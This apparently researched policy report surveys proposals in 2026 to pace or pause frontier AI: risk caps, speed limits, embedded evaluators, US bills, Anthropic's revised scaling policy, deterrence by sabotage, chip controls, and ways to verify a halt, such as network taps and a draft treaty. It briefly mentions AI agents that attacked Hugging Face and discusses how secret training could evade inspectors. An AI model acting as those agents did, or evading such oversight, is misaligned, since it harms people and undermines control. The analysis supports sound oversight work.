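| Length of the dangerous period | Total risk at 1% a month | Total risk at 0.5% a month |
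|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 24% |
| 36 months | 66% | 42% |
| 46 months | 75% | 50% |

The dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed, but pacing is supposed to make it longer. If a company does just enough to keep its monthly risk at 1% and the period lasts 46 months, the total risk is 75%, the same as the AI Futures Project expected from racing. A monthly cap limits the total only if the dangerous period is short or the monthly risk falls. If the limit started at 1% and fell by a tenth every month, the total would not exceed about 26%, however long the period lasted. A government could also limit total risk and make companies share that limit. The AI Futures Project does say that the monthly limit should vary, because the early stages of the period are probably less dangerous than the later ones.

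Even 1% is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident in question could kill far more people than a plane crash.

Inspectors would need to examine nearly everything a company does, including its training methods, its security and its plans for unexpected results. The company might conceal an experiment, or promise precautions that it would drop under pressure from competitors. It could also try to persuade the inspectors that their estimates of the risk were too high. Westover thinks this persuasion would often succeed, because nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects companies to carry on much as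 before because so much money is at stake, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover also thinks a risk cap may slow companies down too late. If a regulator blocks only models that are too dangerous to use, a company can continue until it is close to building one. Someone could then steal its methods and build the dangerous model elsewhere. He compares this to braking only when a car is close to a cliff, even though the brakes may not work as well as the driver thinks. He would prefer a six-month age limit or limits on compute while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

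### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September 2026 plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance. The steps did not have to happen strictly in that order, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

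The embedded evaluators matter most for enforcement. They would report incidents and check whether a company followed its own safety practices. They would also help assess how it trains its models, rather than only testing finished ones. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. A supervisor who works at a bank every day can notice things that the bank might leave out of an annual report.

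Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, after promising to admit them without waiting for its competitors. In early December, the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. An external auditor may have less access than an embedded evaluator, depending on what the company agrees to show. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some of the inspection, because an auditor could wipe the systems' memories afterwards to protect trade secrets. Leicht doubts that people inside a company could always tell whether it was proceeding safely if AI systems were rapidly building their own successors.

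Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation in November:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations that they license would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement.
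5. The government would pace the frontier more generally.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, as well as dangerous training and internal use, through a process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. To pace development generally, he would prefer to bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research.

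Under the speed limit, the most specific part of the plan, a company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The AI Futures Project's age limit works the same way but lasts nine months, three to four and a half times as long as the initial wait.

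Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

These principles are stricter than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, which Sacks thought would eventually burden most of Silicon Valley. Hashim (2026), by contrast, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the leaked draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Both could be right if the draft applied weak rules to too many companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. The November essay is therefore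 an improvement from the critics' point of view, but it is still an outline, and a bill's effect depends heavily on its wording.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

Amodei's second step requires rivals to hold back together, which American antitrust law makes difficult because it prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can delay its own model for as long as it likes. But an agreement between the two leading companies to delay would look a lot like a cartel, since customers would have to wait for better products and neither company would need to worry about losing them to the other.

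Good intentions may not be enough to defend an agreement between AI companies under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise. An agreement that covered only a narrow safety practice might be easier to defend, but one that limited how fast the companies improve their products would be legally risky.

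This is especially unhelpful if the companies are in a stag hunt. Their executives could become confident enough to hold back by discussing their plans and making promises to one another, but their lawyers are likely to advise against it. Amodei wrote only that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Samuel Hammond, whose proposal Mowshowitz quotes, would use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve certain voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and protects participants from some antitrust claims. Hammond imagines an industry consortium with narrow exemptions that let its members share safety practices, report incidents, monitor how they use models internally, pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays. He prefers this approach because he thinks there is little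 time left.

Sacks has already ridiculed an exemption as permission to form a cartel, and his worry has some basis. Leading companies that could lawfully agree on delays might also use their meetings to protect profits or keep out new competitors. The government could reduce that danger by attending the meetings, limiting what the companies may discuss and giving the exemption an expiry date.

Some steps do not require an agreement. A company could publish audited figures on how it uses its compute, as Larsen and Dean propose, so that rivals could see whether it was slowing down. If several companies did this, each might become more willing to hold back. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments that all the companies trust could have a similar effect, but warns that a single company could cause the others to resume racing. Congress could solve the antitrust problem more reliably by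 setting the limits itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

### Three bills before Congress

In September 2026, groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate. They wanted the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also demanded mandatory independent audits and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They called these minimum requirements.

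*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
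| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Government safety standards before internal or external use |
| Power over the pace | No direct limit | Can hold up releases | Can limit the growth of capabilities or of inputs such as compute |

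The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. CAISI could then impose something like the AI Futures Project's compute shares. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

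The MONITOR Act could slow the release of new models, but a company waiting for approval to sell a model might still use it to build the next one. The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a dangerous model but would not set binding federal standards for companies. That falls short of the first demand in the September letter.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the letter called for, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's example. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting development would take effect almost immediately, so the government could stop companies well before it had a routine way to slow them down. The bill has only one Republican sponsor, Maloy, although neither of the other two bills has any.

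### Too weak or too easy to abuse

Advocates of a pause mostly object that pacing would not slow AI enough. Lifland's group estimated the effect of Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. In their median estimate, the wait would delay the point when AI could fully automate AI research by about two months, and the point when it could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

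Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result for superintelligence. They used the same group's model of AI progress, so their result is not independent confirmation. But their explanation does not depend much on the exact numbers. A company that cannot use its newest model can keep using the previous one, which is usually only slightly worse. So the waiting period would apparently gain only a few months of the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

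Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the whole approach. In September he compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

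The comparison is a good argument against a short wait, but a weaker one against pacing in general. A government could extend the wait to nine months or cut research compute close to zero, and at some point development would be so slow that the difference from a pause would hardly matter. Häggström's objection then depends on whether regulators would set strict enough limits before they knew where the danger began. He has good reason to doubt that they would, since the companies would keep asking for looser limits.

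Mowshowitz is more willing to work with these proposals. In August he found the risk cap the most interesting of the four options, despite the difficulty of enforcing it, and he also liked reserving compute for safety. But he considers Anthropic's standard of responsible development "woefully inadequate", and he does not think persuading other companies to match it would justify helping to speed up the race.

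Others worry that a government might abuse the power to slow companies down. The AI Futures Project admits that a risk cap is particularly easy to abuse. Officials who disliked a company could pressure its assessors to call it dangerous, and the company would struggle to prove that their judgement was biased. Officials could also go easy on a company they favoured. A compute limit that applies to everyone is harder to abuse. A company might still bribe an official to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare its records with the limit.

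Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process. Lifland doubts that such a process can prevent disputes while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still thinks the government should be able to block a model. The alternative is to let companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits. Mowshowitz accepts that pacing gives some group worrying power over the direction of AI. But he does not expect a free society to survive by default if one lab's systems are far ahead of everyone else's and nobody can control them.

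Regulators could also slow AI down too much. Westover warns that a risk cap might delay AI's benefits and hold American companies back long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first. Fixed limits can be too strict as well, and Congress may take years to correct a number it has written into law. The SAFE AI Act would give an agency discretion, which allows faster corrections but gives officials more opportunities to favour particular companies. Congress could let the agency choose the limits but require it to apply the same ones to every frontier developer, publish its reasons and defend them in court.

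## Conditional stops, deterrence and resilience

Congress would have to pass any law that slows AI companies, and rival governments would have to sign any treaty that stops them. Other strategies need less agreement. A company can promise to stop under conditions it sets itself. A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival or threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. A society can strengthen its defences whatever the developers do.

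### Promising to stop if safeguards are missing

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for when its models would need stronger safeguards. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that these rules were conditional commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

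If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling gets ahead of safety.

A company can adopt such a policy without anyone else's agreement, which makes it much easier to adopt than a general pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish theirs. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic could do this at reasonable cost, so ASL-3 did little to test whether the company would stop.

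Evan Hubinger, who helped to draft the policy, made the best-known case for this approach in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into scaling policies. He thought that officials don't know what to do with a vague demand to pause, but can enact a policy that names particular tests.

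Hubinger expected those tests to change as models became stronger. He thought developers could reliably evaluate whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried (a capability evaluation), but nobody knew how to establish whether it would try (a safety evaluation). Capability evaluations would be enough at first, because a model too weak to take over poses no takeover risk, whatever its goals. For stronger models, the policy would require a safety evaluation but openly leave it unspecified. A company that got that far would have to stop until researchers understood the inside of a model well enough to specify the evaluation, so it would have a good reason to move people from scaling to that research.

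He also thought a conditional pause was politically easier than an immediate one. Companies would more readily give up possible future profits than present ones, and people who doubted that AI would become dangerous could support a rule that applied only if it did. Once most companies had signed up, governments could force the rest to follow. Holden Karnofsky, who helped promote these policies, hoped for a much broader consensus on conditional pauses than on an immediate one.

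Critics thought the policies mainly gave companies permission to continue. Until a model reaches a threshold, the company can keep scaling and say that it is following its safety policy. The company also chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Karnofsky accepted that governments might mistake such policies for sufficient protection, but considered the risk fairly low. He expected lawmakers to treat the companies' policies as a minimum if voters wanted stricter rules, and thought an industry standard with conditional pauses would be better than nothing if they didn't.

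Early in 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause on their own, and that only policies imposed by regulation could be "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that regulation had always been the second step in his plan. That is a fair defence, but it means the voluntary policies depend on governments acting before competition weakens them.

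### What Anthropic did to its promise

Under competitive pressure, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 with a third version, which no longer commits the company to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December, separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

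An appendix still contains two promises to delay and a weaker promise to make an effort. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for Anthropic roughly means models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
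| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first promise resembles Scott Alexander's surgical pause, in which a careful developer uses its lead to work on safety. The second applies when the industry is already behaving well. Neither covers a close race against careless competitors, where Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can.

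Anthropic had reasons for the change besides not wanting to fall behind less careful rivals. Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND itself described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible", and meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

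The thresholds had also turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer trial in a real laboratory gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company used the safeguards anyway, but evidence that left its own staff unsure was unlikely to persuade other developers to stop.

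People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who took significant responsibility for the change wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The insider admitted that outsiders could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and blamed Anthropic for that. Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A commenter on the insider's post objected that Anthropic could have written the condition about competitors into the policy from the start. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

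The right to revise did exist, but a promise that a company may withdraw when competition intensifies gives little protection in a race, when people would most need it.

A difficult case soon arose under the new policy. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

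Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that Anthropic had told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR had written in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, which in the policy's example would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

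Under a policy like the original one, a company that reached such a threshold without the matching safeguards would have had to stop. Anthropic now plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, run ambitious security projects, and publish reports that outsiders review. Neither promise to delay seems to apply. Amodei wrote in September that AI across the industry was starting to build its own successors, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. No one has shown that all its competitors can contain the risk, either.

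On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the release of its newest model because its programs for detecting misuse were not good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited employees' use of the model and said it might extend the delay in January. This is a conditional stop, although it applies to the model's release and not to training, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to hurt it much.

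### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A company's promise does not stop a foreign government that wants superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments deter one another with threats. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

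A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would expect the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give it good reason to interfere. It could start by spying, then secretly tamper with the training run or hack the data centre's power and cooling, and bomb the building as a last resort. If every government expects this response, none gains much by trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already more or less in this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They had little faith in a voluntary moratorium, since armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger one.

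Sabotage doesn't require a treaty, and governments already have many of the tools. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. But Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching, so sabotage can delay a programme without ending it.

An AI project is probably harder to watch than an enrichment plant, because the dangerous step might be a change in what software does inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. Anthropic said in filings quoted by Zinner that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A foreign intelligence agency would have to notice such an acceleration sooner, with much less information.

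A government relying on deterrence would have to decide when to act. Even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold. The government might act too late if it waited for an unmistakable sign, but setting its limit early enough to be safe would mean threatening ordinary commercial research.

Mistakes could be very dangerous under MAIM because a state has to strike first based on a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see. The victim might treat a raid on its most valuable data centres as the start of a war. Covert sabotage is safer, but engineers may mistake it for an ordinary fault, fix it and carry on. The sabotage would then delay their work without deterring anyone.

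Supporters can reply that deterrence has never required certainty. A government that merely fears sabotage may hold back even if it doesn't know exactly what would trigger it, and a rival can start with small, reversible interference. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate. These precautions help most if a bid for superintelligence needs years of visible construction, and much less if someone can take the last step quickly with chips already in use.

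### Chip controls and the lead they protect

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The policy needs only a few allies to cooperate, because very few countries produce the most important equipment. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants democracies to share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and tighten the current rules.

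Controls matter to the pause debate because a country with a lead can slow down for a time without falling behind. Suppose China is 12 months behind and both countries advance at the same speed. American developers could then stop for 12 months before China drew level, or work at half speed for 24. Now suppose controls leave China short of chips and hold it to three-quarters of its full speed. A complete stop could last 16 months, and work at half speed could last 48. In those 48 months the Americans would do 24 months' worth of development, so they would gain two years for safety work, compared with one year without the controls.

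Chip controls therefore suit a slowdown better than a halt, because a leader that keeps developing AI loses its lead more slowly. This assumes that China cannot catch up by other means, such as stealing a model's weights or learning from published research.

It also assumes that the leader will give up some of its lead to pause. People who think it would be a disaster for China to develop advanced AI first may never feel that the lead is large enough to risk any of it.

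Export controls on chips could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. If the United States denies China chips in order to keep it behind, Chinese officials may see an American proposal to slow down as another attempt to do so. A pause agreed while the United States is ahead would leave China in second place. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign governments would find harder to count. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum belief that whoever first reaches roughly human-level AI wins. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan for democracies as "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

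Amodei hopes that the benefits of joining the democracies' coalition would gradually attract other countries, and ideally the whole world. The offer could include letting China buy more chips if it accepts inspections. There has been some cooperation despite the export controls: in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in November. But neither side has to give up its position in the race to have a hotline, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept a pause. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls while the two countries talk, which makes the controls harder to trade for concessions.

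### Strengthening society's defences

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put much less emphasis on controlling developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will affect the pace of AI's effects more than raw capability will. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on more open-ended work. They want governments to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

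Narayanan and Kapoor made the case for resilience in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the evidence of bad intent lies elsewhere. A spam filter or a bank's fraud team is better placed to stop the crime. They also argued that keeping dangerous AI in a few trusted hands is a brittle strategy, because it can fail completely if one model leaks, whereas many separate defences can fail one at a time. A hospital or software company can improve its own defences without waiting for a treaty, and most of that work is useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong.

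Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI examined the episode in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder called the first public model in the same class. Defenders had a head start of about two months only because Anthropic held its model back.

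Anyone who offers resilience as an alternative to slowing down has a problem, because institutional reform usually takes years. The faster AI improves, the more reformers need a delay. Kapoor and his colleagues can answer that slow adoption already provides much of that delay, because a new model changes little until organisations learn to use it. This is persuasive about jobs, and probably about many kinds of misuse. It is less persuasive about accidents inside AI companies, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without anyone adopting them first.

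Better security would still have made that attack harder, and resilience is a sensible response to any danger that comes as separate harms, each of which society can survive. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that could defeat all of society's defences at once. Resilience might raise the level of capability at which AI becomes uncontrollable, but it couldn't make building such a system safe.

### What could take the place of a pause

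How far resilience can replace a pause therefore depends on the danger. It could replace one for much of the harm criminals might cause with AI, since defenders can learn from each attack. But someone who expects a single loss of control over AI to be irreversible would still want a way to stop development.

Conditional commitments are better as preparation for a pause. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that they should prepare for one, because they could revise the exact conditions later. Companies that have already defined dangerous capabilities and practised holding back models would find a compulsory halt easier to carry out. Export controls could also help, because officials who track advanced chips gather information that a treaty would need. That benefit is smaller if the controls drive China to make chips that nobody else can track.

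MAIM would produce a kind of pause if it worked, since every government would stop short of superintelligence for fear of attack. But governments that relied on spying alone would risk striking a harmless project or missing a dangerous one. To avoid these mistakes, they would have to let each other see what their largest data centres were doing, which is much of what a treaty would require.

Anthropic's remaining promises have the same problem on a smaller scale. Before either promise to delay applies, the company needs good evidence about what its competitors are building or how well they can control it, and competitors have strong reasons to keep this secret. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". If inspectors could overcome this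 secrecy, Anthropic would know when its promises applied, and governments would have less reason to think a general pause impossible.

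## Whether a halt could be verified and enforced

Anthropic is right that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A run is software, and from outside the building it looks much like the same chips running a model for customers. But a frontier run needs many thousands of chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors would therefore look for the chips first, then try to determine what they were being used for. They would also have to watch for research that makes it possible to train a dangerous model with too few chips to detect.

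### Finding the chips

Chips are easiest to count as they leave the factory. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues argue in the commentary on their draft treaty that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Sellers have records of who bought them, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) China's own chip industry is also growing.

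An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such a site needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A government could disguise it as an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit all the smelters too.

Their draft would allow at most 10^24 FLOP for training a model. They estimate how fast clusters of different sizes could reach that limit and how soon inspectors could register them:

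| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Do satellites help? | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

The hardest clusters to find are also the slowest, which helps inspectors a lot. But satellites might miss a cluster of about 1,000 chips, which would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices and could exceed the limit in under two weeks.

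Inspectors looking for clusters of that size would depend more on sales records, site visits and whistleblowers. A secret data centre needs technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are helping to build. The draft would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak.

Some verification could begin quickly. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), by advisers to the United Nations, lists the amount and location of compute among the things inspectors could check now or soon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), researchers at MIRI judged that in less than two years rival governments could be jointly monitoring everything that passes through a data centre's gates. Most data centres already have the fences and cameras needed for this.

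Chips could also report their location, for example by using a secret key to answer a signal. But a government that extracted the key could make a hidden chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state, and in 2025 they expected tamper-resistant ones to take another two to five years. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ordinary inspections could start immediately, as long as governments let inspectors in.

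### Seeing what the chips do

An inspector standing beside a rack of chips cannot tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Many proposals therefore rely on network taps, devices that record the data passing through a data centre's cables. The version in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) would work roughly like this:

1. Taps on every data cable to the outside world calculate a hash, or fingerprint, of everything that passes. The inspectors get the hashes and the owner keeps the data.
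2. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and demand the data behind them. The owner cannot substitute innocent data, because its hash would not match.
3. Computers in a secure facility check whether the data complies with the rules, without revealing the owner's secrets.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar design, which would use computers cut off from all networks to check a random sample of the records. The sample can be very small. If inspectors check one record in 10,000, an owner who falsifies 1,000 records has about a 10% chance of getting caught, but one who falsifies 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. An owner hiding a large training run would probably have to falsify far more records than that.

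According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, taps could help prove that a data centre runs only approved models, does no unreported training and does not use the approved models for forbidden purposes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that someone could still develop AI secretly if inspectors made simpler checks, looking only at a model's total training compute or at the split between training and inference.

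Nobody has finished building such a system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* asks governments and companies which claims they most want the firm's tools to check. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, appeals urgently for engineers to help test and build taps. The project page for *Fides*, an open-source test version, has a summary of Amodo's progress on 17 pieces of engineering, with only four of them active. (The numbers in the summary add up to 18, so the count may be slightly off.)

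### Research that reduces the need for chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, it would be a twenty-seventh of what it is now after three years. A set of 16 H100s, which their draft would not require anyone to register, could then do in 27 days what would take it two years now.

They would therefore ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that perhaps only a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview many of these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to notice, so a research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check.

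Verification has also become harder since the draft came out. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that AI is helping to build its successors, inspectors would also have to check that permitted models were not doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting a new training run.

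### MIRI's draft treaty

The November 2025 draft would give every member country 120 days to move all clusters of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into registered sites. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. If inspectors could not determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

Suppose a company in Shanghai wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount between the draft's two thresholds. China would first have to report the plan to an international technical body and give that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's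 abilities looked worrying. If the company wanted to improve an older model instead, it could use at most 10^23 FLOP.

A country with credible evidence of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would not have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The weakness is that the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. They would initially be the only members of the council that approves inspections, and it could act only if both agreed.

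Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's rule is stronger. If a government requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

The two countries' intelligence agencies are supposed to make up for the veto, since each country could act on its own evidence and a refusal would look suspicious. The council could demand more monitoring, make a violator hand over chips or call for sanctions. If that failed, a member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression.

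Such threats might deter a small country. Against the United States or China, an attack could start a war between nuclear powers, which is also the main danger of relying on MAIM. The treaty would probably last only as long as both countries preferred it to a race. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it is hard to imagine a superpower doing so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite the sanctions that followed. They mention a stronger option, in which each country installs switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips.

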